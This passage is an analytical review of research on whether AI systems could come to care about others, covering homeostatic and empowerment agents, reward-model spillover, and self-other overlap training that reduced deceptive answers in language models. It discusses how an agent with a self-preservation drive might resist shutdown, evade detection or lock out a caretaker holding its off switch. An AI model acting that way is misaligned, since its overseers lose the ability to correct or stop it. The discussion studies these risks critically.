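Consolation raises the same problem of interpretation. James Burkett and colleagues (2016) found that prairie voles groomed a partner more after the partner had received mild shocks out of their sight. The groomers' stress hormones rose to match the partner's, and blocking oxytocin in the anterior cingulate cortex stopped the extra grooming. Because the voles direct their attention to the partner, they seem to make some distinction between self and other. But if grooming also calms the groomer, that distinction might not need to be very clear.

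Ants can give precise help. Elise Nowbahari and colleagues (2009) tied ants of the species *Cataglyphis cursor* down with nylon thread and partly buried them in sand. Nestmates dug, pulled at the victim's legs, carried sand away and bit the thread. They ignored ants from other colonies. They also ignored anaesthetised nestmates, presumably because these gave no signal for help. Erik Frank and colleagues reported in 2024 that Florida carpenter ants treat infected leg wounds according to their position. When the wound is high on the leg, they bite the leg off, which raised survival from under 40 per cent to at least 90 per cent. They only clean wounds lower down, where amputation would probably be too slow to stop the infection.

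If a person did this, we would think she understood the patient's problem well. An ant colony could get the same result from fixed responses to chemical and physical cues. Evolution has refined those responses because nestmates are relatives. So precise helping doesn't establish perspective-taking either, unless the helper can adapt to problems its ancestors never faced.

Chimpanzees have passed a test closer to that. Shinya Yamamoto and colleagues (2012) gave one chimpanzee a task that needed either a stick or a straw, while its neighbour had a tray of seven objects. Neighbours who could see the task usually chose the right tool. When a panel blocked their view, they still handed things over but no longer chose correctly. Neighbours seldom helped unless the other chimpanzee requested something by reaching out.

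Perspective-taking requires some cognitive complexity, since an animal can't fit its help to a new problem without representing that problem somehow. Emotional contagion requires much less. There is no good evidence that having enough complexity for either one produces concern for others.

### The proposal to make machines vulnerable

If concern doesn't come from complexity, it may come from having something to lose. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, note that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals they are. They propose giving machines an overarching goal of their own, self-preservation. Living things pursue this goal through *homeostasis*, keeping conditions such as temperature and energy within the range that life requires. On their account, feelings are the mind's expression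 of the state of life in the body. A robot made of soft materials with built-in sensors could register a cut in its skin as a threat and repair it, which might give it something equivalent to a feeling.

In *Preventing Antisocial Robots* (2023), Leonardo Christov-Moore, Man, Damasio and others connected this idea to the risk from AI. They argued that work on artificial empathy had concentrated on understanding emotions and performing the right responses, and that leaving out affect would promote sociopathic behaviour. They proposed making AI artificially vulnerable and fully empathic. Crable gives their reasoning in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article from the researchers' university. Human sociopaths also learn to respond to emotions in a purely intellectual way, and this hardly stops them doing harm. An AI has even less to restrain it, because it has no pain or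 death of its own to fear.

The comparison identifies a real danger but doesn't establish how to remedy it. An AI with only cognitive empathy lacks both affective sharing and concern, so we can't infer which of the two it needs from the fact that it is dangerous. The machine whose only goal is human welfare would have concern without feeling, and the argument doesn't show that such a machine is impossible.

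According to Crable, developers could designate some internal variables as the AI's "health", which undesired actions would upset and good actions would stabilise. If developers decide which actions do this, the health variable is just a reward. This would also be difficult in practice, because they would have to specify the undesired actions in advance, and Jonas Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, says in the same article that nobody can predict every decision an AI might make. Linking the variable to how people are faring would avoid the need for a list, but then the AI's good behaviour would depend on its link to other people rather than on having a "health" of its own.

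### Would vulnerability lead to care by itself?

In the most ambitious version of the proposal, nobody would need to install that link. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, describe an agent that is part of its environment, so events can damage its sensors, limbs or decision-making. It can also enter *terminal states*, from which nothing it does will let it recover. They argue that to avoid these states for a long time, the agent should maximise its *empowerment*, roughly how much its actions influence what happens next.

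In the simplest case, where each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. A robot that can reach eight rooms has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. A robot in a terminal state can reach only that state, so it has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If a caretaker holds keys to eight more rooms and opens them on request, the first robot can reach sixteen rooms and has 4 bits. It keeps the extra bit only while the caretaker is alive and willing, so it has a reason to look after her.

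Christov-Moore and colleagues think that this could develop into something deeper. Such an agent has no sharp boundary with its surroundings and controls even its own body imperfectly, so it might come to model reliable partners as extensions of itself and protect their options as it protects its own. The researchers expect long time horizons to favour this, because an agent that gains by restricting others tends to reduce its own future options too.

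Like the townspeople who sell scrap to the wire mill, the caretaker in this argument has instrumental value, which she loses when the robot gets its own keys. If she also holds the off switch, the robot may gain more by locking her out. The idea of an expanding self might connect usefulness to concern, but it extends protection to those who are reliable and well coordinated with the agent, and a frightened or confused patient is neither.

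The 2025 paper also cites an "agent-and-pet" simulation in which an agent gave up some of its own freedom of action to let the pet move about more. The agent had no explicit goal of helping. It was built to maximise the variety of its future actions and states, and it helped the pet only when its representation included the pet's states. Those states then counted towards the variety it was maximising.

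### What happens when needs are linked

Yoshida and Man modelled their food-sharing task on de Waal's finding that capuchin monkeys share food through a mesh. Their agents helped only when a partner's hunger counted towards their own drive. Yoshida and Man define vulnerability as a vicious circle in which an agent's poor condition makes it less able to look after itself.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), a fuller study, gives the numbers that explain the result. The Possessor, the agent with the food, has a drive of −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, when its energy is high, and −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, when it is low. Suppose its energy is high and its Partner is hungry. Passing the food carries a 10 per cent risk that its own energy will drop, which would raise its drive by about 2.94, so the expected loss is about 0.1 × 2.94 = 0.29. Without coupling, the Possessor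 gains nothing by passing the food. With the Partner's drive counted at half weight, it gains about 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47.

Eating was always the best choice for the uncoupled Possessor, and seeing the Partner's hunger could not have changed that. Helping came from a term in the drive and needed hardly any complexity, since the network that learned to share had a hidden layer of only 16 units.

In the test where both agents moved around a field, an agent whose energy fell too low could no longer move and depended on its partner to bring food. Either agent could also be injured at random, so even uncoupled agents had some reason to keep each other alive, yet they didn't learn to help. This is only weak evidence against the idea that shared vulnerability is enough, because the chance of injury was 0.0005 per step, or about 5 per cent over 100 steps, and training discounted a reward 100 steps away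 to about 37 per cent of its value. A more far-sighted agent in a more dangerous world might have learned to help for selfish reasons.

Yoshida and Man also removed the agents' direct access to each other's needs. Each agent instead displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its internal state. The Possessor learned to infer its own states from its own expressions, then applied the same method to the Partner. This is a small working version of the perception-action model, with an explicit decoding step. In a task where the Possessor had to carry food along a line, pairs survived for about 350 steps when the Possessor only read the Partner's state, about 2,150 with coupling alone, and up to about 2,800 with both.

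The method worked because both agents expressed their states in exactly the same way, which a robot and a human would not. A robot that expressed low battery by slowing down might think that a calm, tired person is starving and that a person who smiles through back pain is well. Even a decoder with random, untrained settings helped the Partner survive longer in this task, which Yoshida and Man leave for further experiments to explain.

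In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) reproduced the main result with a hand-built controller whose every step can be inspected. The agent plans by predicting its own internal state and scores only that state. A partner's distress matters only because a fraction λ of it is added to the agent's own. In a one-step task, the agent switched from eating the food to passing it to its partner when λ reached about 0.91. Eating left the agent with 0.79 units of energy and the partner with 0.19, while passing left them with 0.54 and 0.44.

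Sanyal then disabled parts of the controller in a longer task, where the agent had to fetch food and carry it down a corridor. Helping stopped when he cut the coupling or fed the agent a false reading of the partner's energy. But coupling didn't always lead to a rescue. When living and moving used more energy, no value of λ he tried got food to the partner in time. He also acknowledges that observation alone had no effect because his design let it influence the agent's choices only through the coupling, so the result doesn't rule out observation alone leading to helping in a richer system.

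In the experiments, Sanyal's agent cannot escape another's distress the way a person might by leaving the room. If it could switch off the coupling that makes it share that distress, it could eat the food itself and score higher than it would by helping, because it would have more energy and no shared distress. Affective sharing without concern is therefore a fragile basis for good treatment if the agent can modify itself.

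### Concern without anything at stake

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that have no body to maintain and cannot die. The agents are based on active inference, a theory in which agents choose actions partly to bring about the outcomes they prefer and partly to reduce their uncertainty. They play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each agent earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Each agent gives weight 1 − λ to its own payoff and λ to its partner's.

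In a single round, if the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3(1 − λ) + 3λ = 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − λ), so cooperating is better when λ is above 0.4. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5λ and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when λ is above 0.2. An agent with λ = 0.6 should therefore cooperate whatever it expects its partner to do.

The simulations gave the same result. Two agents with λ = 0.6 both cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds, while two agents with λ = 0 almost never did, even when they could learn to predict each other. This clearly separates prediction from concern, but the design made the second result almost inevitable, because the agents looked only one round ahead, and in a single round a selfish agent does better by defecting whatever its partner does.

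Planning further ahead can make an agent more cooperative without adding any concern for its partner. With λ = 0.3, agents facing a partner that copied their previous move cooperated in 47 per cent of rounds when they planned one round ahead and in about 95 per cent when they planned two. The extra cooperation was instrumental, because the agents expected the partner to return the favour. Planning further ahead made little difference against partners whose behaviour didn't depend on the agents' moves.

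These agents behaved as if they had concern although nothing threatened their existence, while Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents had needs of their own and didn't help. In these simulations, vulnerability was neither necessary nor sufficient for helping, which depended on whether the agent's choices took the other's condition into account. Vulnerability might still make concern more robust or explain how it develops. Albarracin and colleagues set λ by hand, and they say that their model can be used to study the effects of such a weight but not its origin.

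### A motive to protect itself

A machine that has something to lose also has a reason to protect itself. Man and Damasio cite Omohundro, but they want to build in the drive for self-preservation that he regarded as a hazard. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes their response to worries about dangerous robots: an "obligatory link" to others' feelings would make such a machine ethical and sociable. Their response depends on that link, because a machine with the drive but not the link would be more dangerous than one with neither.

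Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent with a motive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share our priorities. The first claim is somewhat plausible for a paperclip maximiser, which has no use for a living world beyond the materials in it. But it values its own survival only as a means, so it would let people switch it off if a better machine were going to take over the work. An agent that values survival as an end in itself would lose by that exchange, because in their framework permanent shutdown is the terminal state it exists to avoid.

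Shared priorities probably would not settle this either, because two people who both want to live can still fight over the last of the water. Crable warns that threatening an AI with shutdown could encourage it to evade detection. An AI with a built-in fear of shutdown would have that incentive even when no one was threatening it.

How the agent resolves such conflicts depends on the weight it gives to others. At Yoshida and Man's weight of 0.5, an agent that can prevent only one of two equal losses prevents its own. A much higher weight can make an agent easy to exploit. When Albarracin's group matched an agent at λ = 0.6 with a partner that always defected, the agent predicted the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating. It earned nothing while its partner earned 5 a round. If a machine like that inferred needs from outward expressions, people could also control it by faking distress.

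Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting the weight change with the partner's behaviour, and they are working on a version in which the agent's own resources regulate it. This could protect the agent from exploitation. But if the agent's concern for people fell whenever its resources ran low, that concern would no longer protect them in a shortage, when they and the agent would be most likely to compete for the same things.

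## Whether concern for others comes free with learned rewards

In the simulations by Albarracin's group and by Yoshida and Man, the researchers chose how much weight an agent gave to its partner's welfare. Beren Millidge thinks an agent might acquire such a weight on its own, even if all its rewards concerned only itself. If he is right, an agent trained for a purely selfish purpose could come to care about people by accident. Steven Byrnes thinks this concern would disappear on its own almost at once.

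### How someone else's pain could come to count

*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* starts from the learned reward model, which has to score situations that the agent has never been in. Millidge's argument goes roughly like this:

1. The world model represents each situation as a long list of numbers, and similar situations get similar lists.
2. An efficient world model reuses its concepts. It learns one idea of a burned hand and applies it to everybody, because separate concepts for itself and for others would take about twice the memory and data.
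3. The agent's representation of its own burned hand is therefore close to its representation of yours.
4. The reward model has learned that its own burned hand is bad, and it gives similar scores to similar representations.
5. It therefore scores your burned hand as bad too, and an agent that plans with these scores will tend to avoid burning you.

Millidge regards the last step as an error by the reward model, since your burn doesn't hurt the agent. He calls the result "proto-empathy". It is closer to concern than to affective sharing, because the score influences what the agent does whether or not the agent feels anything. He attributes wincing to a different circuit, centred on the amygdala, which learns to predict bodily reactions such as flinching and makes the same kind of error when it detects signs of pain in somebody else.

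The argument covers only agents with a learned reward model, so it doesn't apply to AIXI or to Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser.

If empathy comes from closeness in the world model, it should vary by degree and be stronger towards those who resemble us. Millidge points out that people do empathise more with their own group, and more with species closely related to ours. This fits his theory, but it would also fit one in which evolution favoured kindness to relatives and allies. Rats raised with another strain freed strangers of that strain but not strangers of their own, which fits his theory only if familiarity affects the representation more than bodily likeness does.

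### Tofu and feta

Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that similarity is not enough. Tofu and feta look alike, and people can pick up both with a fork, but no sensible adult likes feta because he likes tofu. A child who had eaten only tofu might feel positive about a first piece of feta. That feeling would stop mattering with the first bite, or earlier if somebody told the child it was a different food.

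Byrnes thinks the same applies to a man eating tofu and his friend Ahmed eating tofu. The man tastes the tofu and feels full only when he eats it himself. His world model has to separate the two cases, or it would make absurd predictions about whether he should chew. His reward model then learns from each case separately, so every time Ahmed eats and the man gets no reward, the score for Ahmed's eating moves closer to zero.

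Byrnes accepts two parts of Millidge's account. He agrees that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. He also agrees that some of the overlap between self and other is permanent, since thinking about eating tofu and thinking about someone else eating it probably activate some of the same brain cells, those that represent tofu. But he doesn't think this overlap motivates anyone.

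A reader objected that pleasure sometimes carries over from one thing to another. If picking up tofu with a fork feels good, picking up feta should too. Byrnes answered that this depends on why it feels good. Someone who enjoys the sensation of the fork sliding in will also enjoy it with feta, but someone who only wants the taste of tofu won't. People dislike being punched because it hurts, and a punch to Ahmed doesn't hurt anyone else. It might remind a sociopath of being punched himself, but he would quickly realise that he had nothing to worry about.

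### The dispute in numbers

A small calculation can show where the two positions part. Suppose a reward model describes each situation with two features. *Pain* is 1 if somebody is in pain and 0 otherwise. *Self* is 1 if the situation is the agent's own and 0 if it is someone else's. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

score = a × pain + b × self

The agent's own pain brings a reward of −1, and its own painless moments bring 0. A weight of a = −1 on *pain* and b = 0 on *self* fits both rewards exactly. When another person is in pain, *pain* is 1 and *self* is 0, so the score is −1. The agent therefore rates another person's pain as being as bad as its own, even though it has never been rewarded or punished for anyone else's pain.

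Now let the agent see somebody else in pain and receive a reward of 0. No choice of a and b fits all three observations, so the model uses *least squares*, which means that it picks the weights with the smallest total squared error:

(a + b + 1)² + b² + a²

This is smallest when a and b are both −1/3, so the score for another's pain is now −1/3. The last case adds a third feature, pain × self, which is 1 only when the agent itself is in pain. A weight of −1 on this feature and 0 on the others fits every observation, and the score for another's pain becomes 0.

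| Reward model | Own pain | Own painless moment | Another's pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, own experience only | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Two features, after seeing another's pain bring 0 | −2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Three features, same observations | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The two-feature model serves the agent badly, because the agent can't stop minding other people's pain without also ceasing to mind its own. The same weight, a, applies to both, and it is the whole difference between how the agent scores its own pain and its own painless moments. After n observations of another's pain bringing a reward of 0, a is −1/(2n + 1), or about −0.05 when n is 10. The agent then scores its own pain at −0.52 and its own comfort at −0.48, so it has little reason to take its hand out of a fire. Training would strongly favour any change that let the model combine the two features.

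So the spillover lasts only if the agent gets little feedback about others' pain or its reward model lacks the capacity to separate the cases. A modest amount of feedback could nearly eliminate it. If each observation closes a tenth of the gap between the score and the actual reward, a score of −1 shrinks to −0.35 after 10 observations and to less than a hundredth of its original size after 44.

### Brains and AI systems

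Neither condition seems to hold for human brains. People constantly see others eat, stub their toes and catch colds without tasting or feeling anything themselves. Adults can also easily tell their own pain from someone else's. If the calculation were a full explanation, adults would feel no concern for others, but many do.

Byrnes had raised this problem in the comments on Millidge's post, using chocolate as the example. One of Millidge's answers was that people do lose a lot of empathy with age and experience, and become desensitised to things they see often. Byrnes agreed that he might stop cringing if he saw people punched in the stomach day after day, but he thought he would mostly be learning to direct his attention elsewhere, because cringing is unpleasant. Millidge thought real unlearning was more likely, because if Byrnes were right, people would also seek out chances to share in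 others' pleasure.

Millidge also suggested that the brain may use the spillover. When the signal fires, another region could check whether the person is a friend or an enemy and then issue a real reward or punishment. In the calculation, a friend's pain might then bring −0.5 instead of 0, so the spillover would no longer be an error, and the three-feature model would learn that score and keep it. This would explain why concern lasts, but it gives up much of the claim that concern comes free, because evolution would have had to supply that region. Byrnes asked how the region could tell friends from enemies, and Millidge had no detailed answer.

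Flinching may be different because, as Byrnes points out, unnecessary flinches do little harm. If 2 per cent of flashes at the edge of someone's vision precede a blow to the stomach, it is worth tensing up 50 times to be ready once. The brain might therefore learn very slowly from false alarms. If so, a simple form of affective sharing could survive as an uncorrected error even where concern did not.

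Millidge cites a brain-recording study of adolescents who grew up amid the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Both Israeli and Palestinian participants initially showed an empathic response to people on either side, then suppressed it for the other side. This fits his view that empathy comes first and people learn to limit it. But the participants had already received years of feedback, so an initial response that was only a learning error should have mostly disappeared. The result seems to fit an innate mechanism at least as well.

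Large AI systems have plenty of capacity, and Millidge agreed with commenters that strong optimisation would probably remove the spillover. But these systems may get less feedback than a brain does. A model rewarded for passing software tests might hardly ever encounter someone's suffering in training, so little would correct its scores for suffering. Developers also usually fix a model's weights before releasing it, whereas Byrnes thinks rewards keep updating people's desires throughout life. Any spillover left at the end of an AI's training could therefore persist.

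One commenter doubted, however, that AI systems and humans have enough experience in common for an AI's learned rewards to spill over into concern for humans, since people can empathise with pain partly because they have felt it. Millidge replied that much depends on how an AI represents itself, which will depend on the descriptions of AI in its training data. Another commenter pointed out that the wrong thing might carry over. An agent that models your love of chocolate could end up wanting chocolate for itself, and would then compete with you for it.

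Millidge's most practical suggestion is for developers to use the effect as a "hook". If a partly trained system already had some concern for others, further training could reward and extend that concern before optimisation removed it. He accepts that making this robust would be most of the work. He also proposes limiting how hard a system optimises, for example by adding randomness to its choices or penalising it for straying far from human behaviour. A critic replied that measuring and limiting optimisation might be nearly as hard as making AI safe in general. A system limited in these ways would also no longer be a pure single-goal optimiser.

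### Kindness that pays

Selfish rewards could lead to kindness in another way. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that in a very social environment, other people's welfare often predicts one's own. A baby whose smile pleases its mother may be more likely to get fed. Feedback would then strengthen the baby's interest in her happiness instead of correcting it.

Byrnes thinks this explains only kindness out of self-interest, which would end when it stopped being useful. As a child he learned not to drive because it was illegal and dangerous, and once he was old enough he began driving without hesitation. People likewise stop wearing winter coats in the tropics. The wire mill's kindness was also self-interested, since it traded fairly with the townspeople only until force became profitable.

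Matthew Barnett, another participant, replied that people turn some useful rules into moral principles. In a society that punishes theft, most people come to believe that stealing is wrong, so they don't start stealing as soon as they could get away with it. Byrnes answered that usefulness can't be the explanation, because wearing comfortable shoes and using a bookmark are generally useful too, but nobody considers it immoral not to do them. He thinks most people have an innate drive to follow the norms of people they admire. Barnett agreed that only some useful habits become moral principles, and suggested that this depends partly on whether people teach them in moral terms.

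Both explanations rely on more than reward for useful behaviour. An agent with no innate interest in norms and no one to teach it which habits are moral would have no obvious reason to keep a kind habit that meant making fewer paperclips.

### What evolution may have added

In his 2024 post *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out largely random and learns during life. The Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains machinery specified by the genes and determines what counts as rewarding. He thinks human concern for others originates in the Steering Subsystem.

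Byrnes makes a more detailed proposal in *Social drives 1* (2025): a single circuit produces four kinds of social reward. The kind someone gets depends on whether the circuit treats the other person as a friend or an enemy, and whether the other person is thinking about them.

| | The other person is a friend | The other person is an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| **Is not thinking about me** | *Sympathy Reward*: it feels good if they are happy and bad if they suffer | *Schadenfreude Reward*: it feels good if they suffer and bad if they are happy |
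| **Is thinking about me** | *Approval Reward*: it feels good if they like or admire me | *Provocation Reward*: it feels good to pick a fight with them |

Byrnes uses the example of a large spider to explain why people don't unlearn Sympathy Reward. Genes can build a detector for a spider in view, but not for one behind the sofa. If only the learned reward model linked the two, a person could close her eyes, find that nothing bad happened, and soon stop worrying about spiders she couldn't see. Byrnes proposes that the brain also has predictors that act before the reward signal. When she merely thinks of the hidden spider, these predictors trigger a real negative reward, so her reward model has nothing to correct. The thought of a friend in pain, even one far away, would work the same way.

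This mechanism would solve the problem of tofu and feta because it changes the rewards themselves, but it would not help an AI that lacked it. The proposal is also still a hypothesis. Byrnes says that the groups of neurons involved are hypothetical, and he doubts that psychological experiments could settle the matter, since he could easily explain either result. This calls for caution, because a theory that can explain every likely result gets little support from any of them.

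A study by psychologists at the University of Southern California could be read as supporting either Millidge or Byrnes. Participants began to care more about someone after that person's joy was linked to a reward for the participant, and the effect lasted after the rewards stopped. This may favour Millidge, because the effect should have faded if learning simply erased spillover. But Byrnes could say that the pairing made the person seem like a friend, and that real Sympathy Rewards then sustained the concern. The effect was also subtle, so it is weak evidence for anything as strong as ordinary human compassion.

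Byrnes thinks Sympathy Reward wouldn't make people reliably kind. The bad feeling from seeing someone suffer stops when that person recovers, but also when the observer looks away. People can also come to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as a sort of machine, or persuade themselves that she is fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. He explains this partly by Approval Reward, because people like to think of themselves as someone others would admire for compassion.

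He also thinks Sympathy Reward gives people some motive to make others happy against their will, for example by slipping an antidepressant into someone's drink. Approval Reward usually prevents this. A powerful AI that had only Sympathy Reward could sedate everyone, or kill them painlessly so that nobody was left to suffer. Copying only this part of human psychology could therefore be dangerous even if it worked as intended.

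### Calls to build concern in

If learned rewards don't produce concern for others, developers might try to build it in. The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called for this at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*. Hinton expects capable AI agents to try to stay alive and gain more control. He thinks people should stop trying to dominate them and developers should instead give them "maternal instincts". He argued that a baby controlling its mother is the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

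Hinton added that most of these AI mothers wouldn't want to get rid of their instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. This is Bostrom's argument about goal preservation, applied to a kinder goal. But it applies only once the machine cares about us, and Entrepreneur reported that Hinton did not know how to achieve that technically.

Maternal care is also unlikely to appear by default. Byrnes notes that in mice it depends on particular hormones and groups of cells in the hypothalamus. A mother's instinct is usually directed at her own child, so a machine would need some way to treat all of humanity as its child. Babies also have little say in where the family lives, so even if Hinton's plan worked, people might be in the position of the townspeople whom the mill rehoused comfortably without asking them.

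The computer scientist Yann LeCun replied that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own idea, "objective-driven AI". According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control*, LeCun would hardwire AI systems to pursue only objectives that people gave them, within guardrails. The two guardrails he considers essential are empathy and submission to humans. He would add many simpler ones, such as a rule against running people over.

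Hinton and LeCun disagree more than LeCun's reply suggests. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that Hinton thinks trying to keep machines permanently subservient won't work, while LeCun makes submission one of his two main requirements. A hardwired guardrail would avoid Byrnes's objection, since learning couldn't remove it. But an empathy guardrail needs a measure of how people are faring, whereas a rule against running people over needs only a way to detect people on the road. Developers would probably have to train a model to provide that measure, and then worry about how well the model generalised.

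### Training a network to treat self and other alike

Bart Bussmann, Jacqueline Heinerman and Joel Lehman tried to engineer empathy in 2019 with Empathic DQN. A DQN, or deep Q-network, learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring in the long run. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, explain that the empathic version reduces harmful behaviour by simulating another agent's perspective. They object that its reliance on hand-coded mechanisms makes it hard to scale up. But hand-coding has an advantage, because a step that programmers write into an agent won't fade when the agent learns that other people's pain doesn't reduce its own reward.

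Carauleanu and colleagues at the company AE Studio instead changed how a network represents itself and others. They took the idea from neuroscience. People who have performed extreme acts of altruism show more overlap between their responses to their own distress and to other people's, and people with psychopathic traits show less. These are correlations, so the overlap could result from caring about others rather than cause it.

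Self-other overlap is the degree to which a system represents itself and another in the same way in similar situations. To increase it, the researchers used pairs of prompts. One prompt told a language model that it had the goal of stealing an item, and asked which room it would suggest to itself. The other gave that goal to someone called Bob, and asked which room the model would suggest to Bob. The researchers ran both prompts through the network and compared its *activations*, the numbers that it computes on the way to an answer, at one chosen layer. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, was the mean squared difference:

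Loss = (1/n) × Σ (self activation − other activation)²

For example, if two activations are 0.2 and 0.9 for the self prompt and 0.6 and 0.5 for the Bob prompt, each pair differs by 0.4 and the loss is 0.16. Lowering the loss makes the network process the two prompts more similarly. In terms of the earlier calculation, this shrinks the features that separate self from other, which is the reverse of the learning Byrnes describes.

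In the main test, the model had to imagine itself in a house with Bob, a burglar. Both wanted to steal an expensive item, but only the model knew which room it was in, and Bob asked where it was. If the model directed him to a room with a cheap item, the researchers counted the answer as deceptive. They trained each model five times from different random starting points and tested every version on 250 variants of the story. They also tried "Treasure Hunt", in which the model could mislead or help a rival searching for something valuable. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers.

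| Model | Before training | When told to be honest | After training | "Treasure Hunt", after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 | 99.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 100 | 9.4 | 0 |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100 | 100 | 2.7 | 0 |

Before training, all three models deceived the rival in "Treasure Hunt" almost every time. After training, the two larger models stopped, but the smallest, with 7 billion parameters, hardly changed. In another scenario, about a key to an escape room, its deception rate fell from 98.8 to 59.2 per cent. What the smallest model learned did not carry over reliably to a new story. The larger models' general abilities declined slightly. On a test that scores assistants' answers out of 10, Gemma fell from 8.81 to 8.40 and CalmeRys from 8.96 to 8.50.

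The models didn't simply lose track of who was who. In another scenario, the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, and the model had to report where Bob thought it was. Mistral and Gemma still scored 100 per cent after training, and CalmeRys fell from 100 to 95.2 per cent.

It is less clear that overlap caused the change in behaviour. The difference between self and other representations, averaged across one type of layer, fell for Mistral and CalmeRys. This average didn't change for Gemma, so the researchers measured another type of layer and found a drop from 11 to 7.67. That drop is weaker evidence because they looked for it only after the first measure had failed. The starting rates may also depend on details of the test, since a conference abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* gives a fall from 95.2 to 15.9 per cent for Mistral.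 Independent replications, if there are any, are hard to find.

### Why honesty towards a burglar is not concern

The burglar scenario is a poor test of concern because an honest answer helps Bob steal. A model that cared about the owner of the house would have a good reason to mislead Bob or refuse to answer. The test also doesn't show that the model cares about Bob, since it never has to choose between his welfare and another goal it was trained to pursue.

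The training prompts suggest a simpler explanation. If a model wants the expensive item and is asked which room it would recommend to itself, it would naturally name the room that contains the item. Training pushed the model to process the question about Bob in the same way, so it may have learned to give him the answer it would give itself. In one of the answers that Carauleanu and colleagues present as honest, the model directs Bob to the right room and then explains that the plastic fork in the other room is "a decoy to mislead others". The recommendation had changed, but that explanation doesn't read as though the model had come to care about Bob.

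Carauleanu and colleagues also tested the method on agents that move around a simulated space. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, and a red agent that doesn't know follows the blue one. The researchers first rewarded the blue agent for luring the red one to the false landmark. They then added a self-other overlap loss while keeping the deceptive reward, and the blue agent behaved much more like one that had never had a reason to deceive. This is evidence that an extra training term can reduce deception even when the reward favours it.

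It is weak evidence of concern, though, because of how the researchers defined the two cases. For the "self" case, they recorded the blue agent's activations when it couldn't see the red agent. For the "other" case, they altered the same observation so that the red agent was nearby. Making these activations more similar could teach the blue agent to ignore the red one and head for the goal. Ignoring its follower would keep the blue agent from deceiving it, but wouldn't lead the blue agent to help.

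A better test would include cases where concern for someone and treating them like oneself lead to different actions. The woman with the injured back wants someone else to carry the boxes, but a robot that treated her as it treats itself might expect her to lift her share. Researchers could also run the trained models on ManagerBench. If the models protected the farm workers more than before, but not the furniture, that would be much better evidence that overlap had produced something like concern.

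It would also help to know how long the effect lasts. In the experiment with moving agents, the researchers applied the overlap loss throughout the 10,000 training episodes. If Byrnes is right, further training on the deceptive reward without this loss would teach the blue agent to pay attention to the red one again.

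## What a model learns about people from human data

The language models in the self-other overlap experiments could report where Bob believed an object was. Nobody had programmed this ability into them, so they presumably learned it from human writing. If any network that learns from enough human text does the same, a capable system might learn to model what people want, whatever goal it later has.

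### Why predicting text rewards knowledge of people

During pretraining, a language model gives a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Training lowers the model's loss, −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual continuation. Suppose a story says that Anna has hurt her back and wants to keep it secret. A colleague asks her to carry some boxes, and she replies that she has a call in five minutes. A network that tracks only the topic might give this reply a probability of 0.1, and one that also represents her wish to hide the injury 0.6. Their losses are 2.3 and 0.5, so training favours the second network.

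Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about feelings in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. A frustrated customer phrases a message differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one, so a network that represents their emotions can better predict what they will say and do.

This learning mostly happens before developers train the network for a particular job, so a company that wanted a system to maximise sales would probably start from a network that already represented what customers like and fear. But the training loss doesn't favour kindness. To continue a kidnapper's letter well, a network has to represent what would frighten the family, and siding with them wouldn't lower the loss.

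### A capable system that never learned about people

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, using the rules but no human games. Its network gives each position a value v between −1, a certain loss, and +1, a certain win. When the program looks ahead to the opponent's turn, it uses the same network from the opponent's side of the board and counts the opponent's prospects as −v, so a position worth +0.6 to the program is worth −0.6 to the opponent.

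AlphaZero predicts its opponent's moves by simulating what it would play in the opponent's position, and it gives the opponent's success a weight of −1. It doesn't represent whether a human opponent is bored, proud or close to tears, because none of this changes which moves are legal or who wins.

This is a limited counterexample to the idea that capability alone brings knowledge of human preferences, because a board game involves almost nothing about people. The pebble-collecting agent that Silver and colleagues imagined would have to persuade people to help it, and it could learn what they wanted by dealing with them, even without human text. The idea that capability brings such knowledge is most plausible for systems that learn from human data or have to work among humans.

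### Tests of theory of mind

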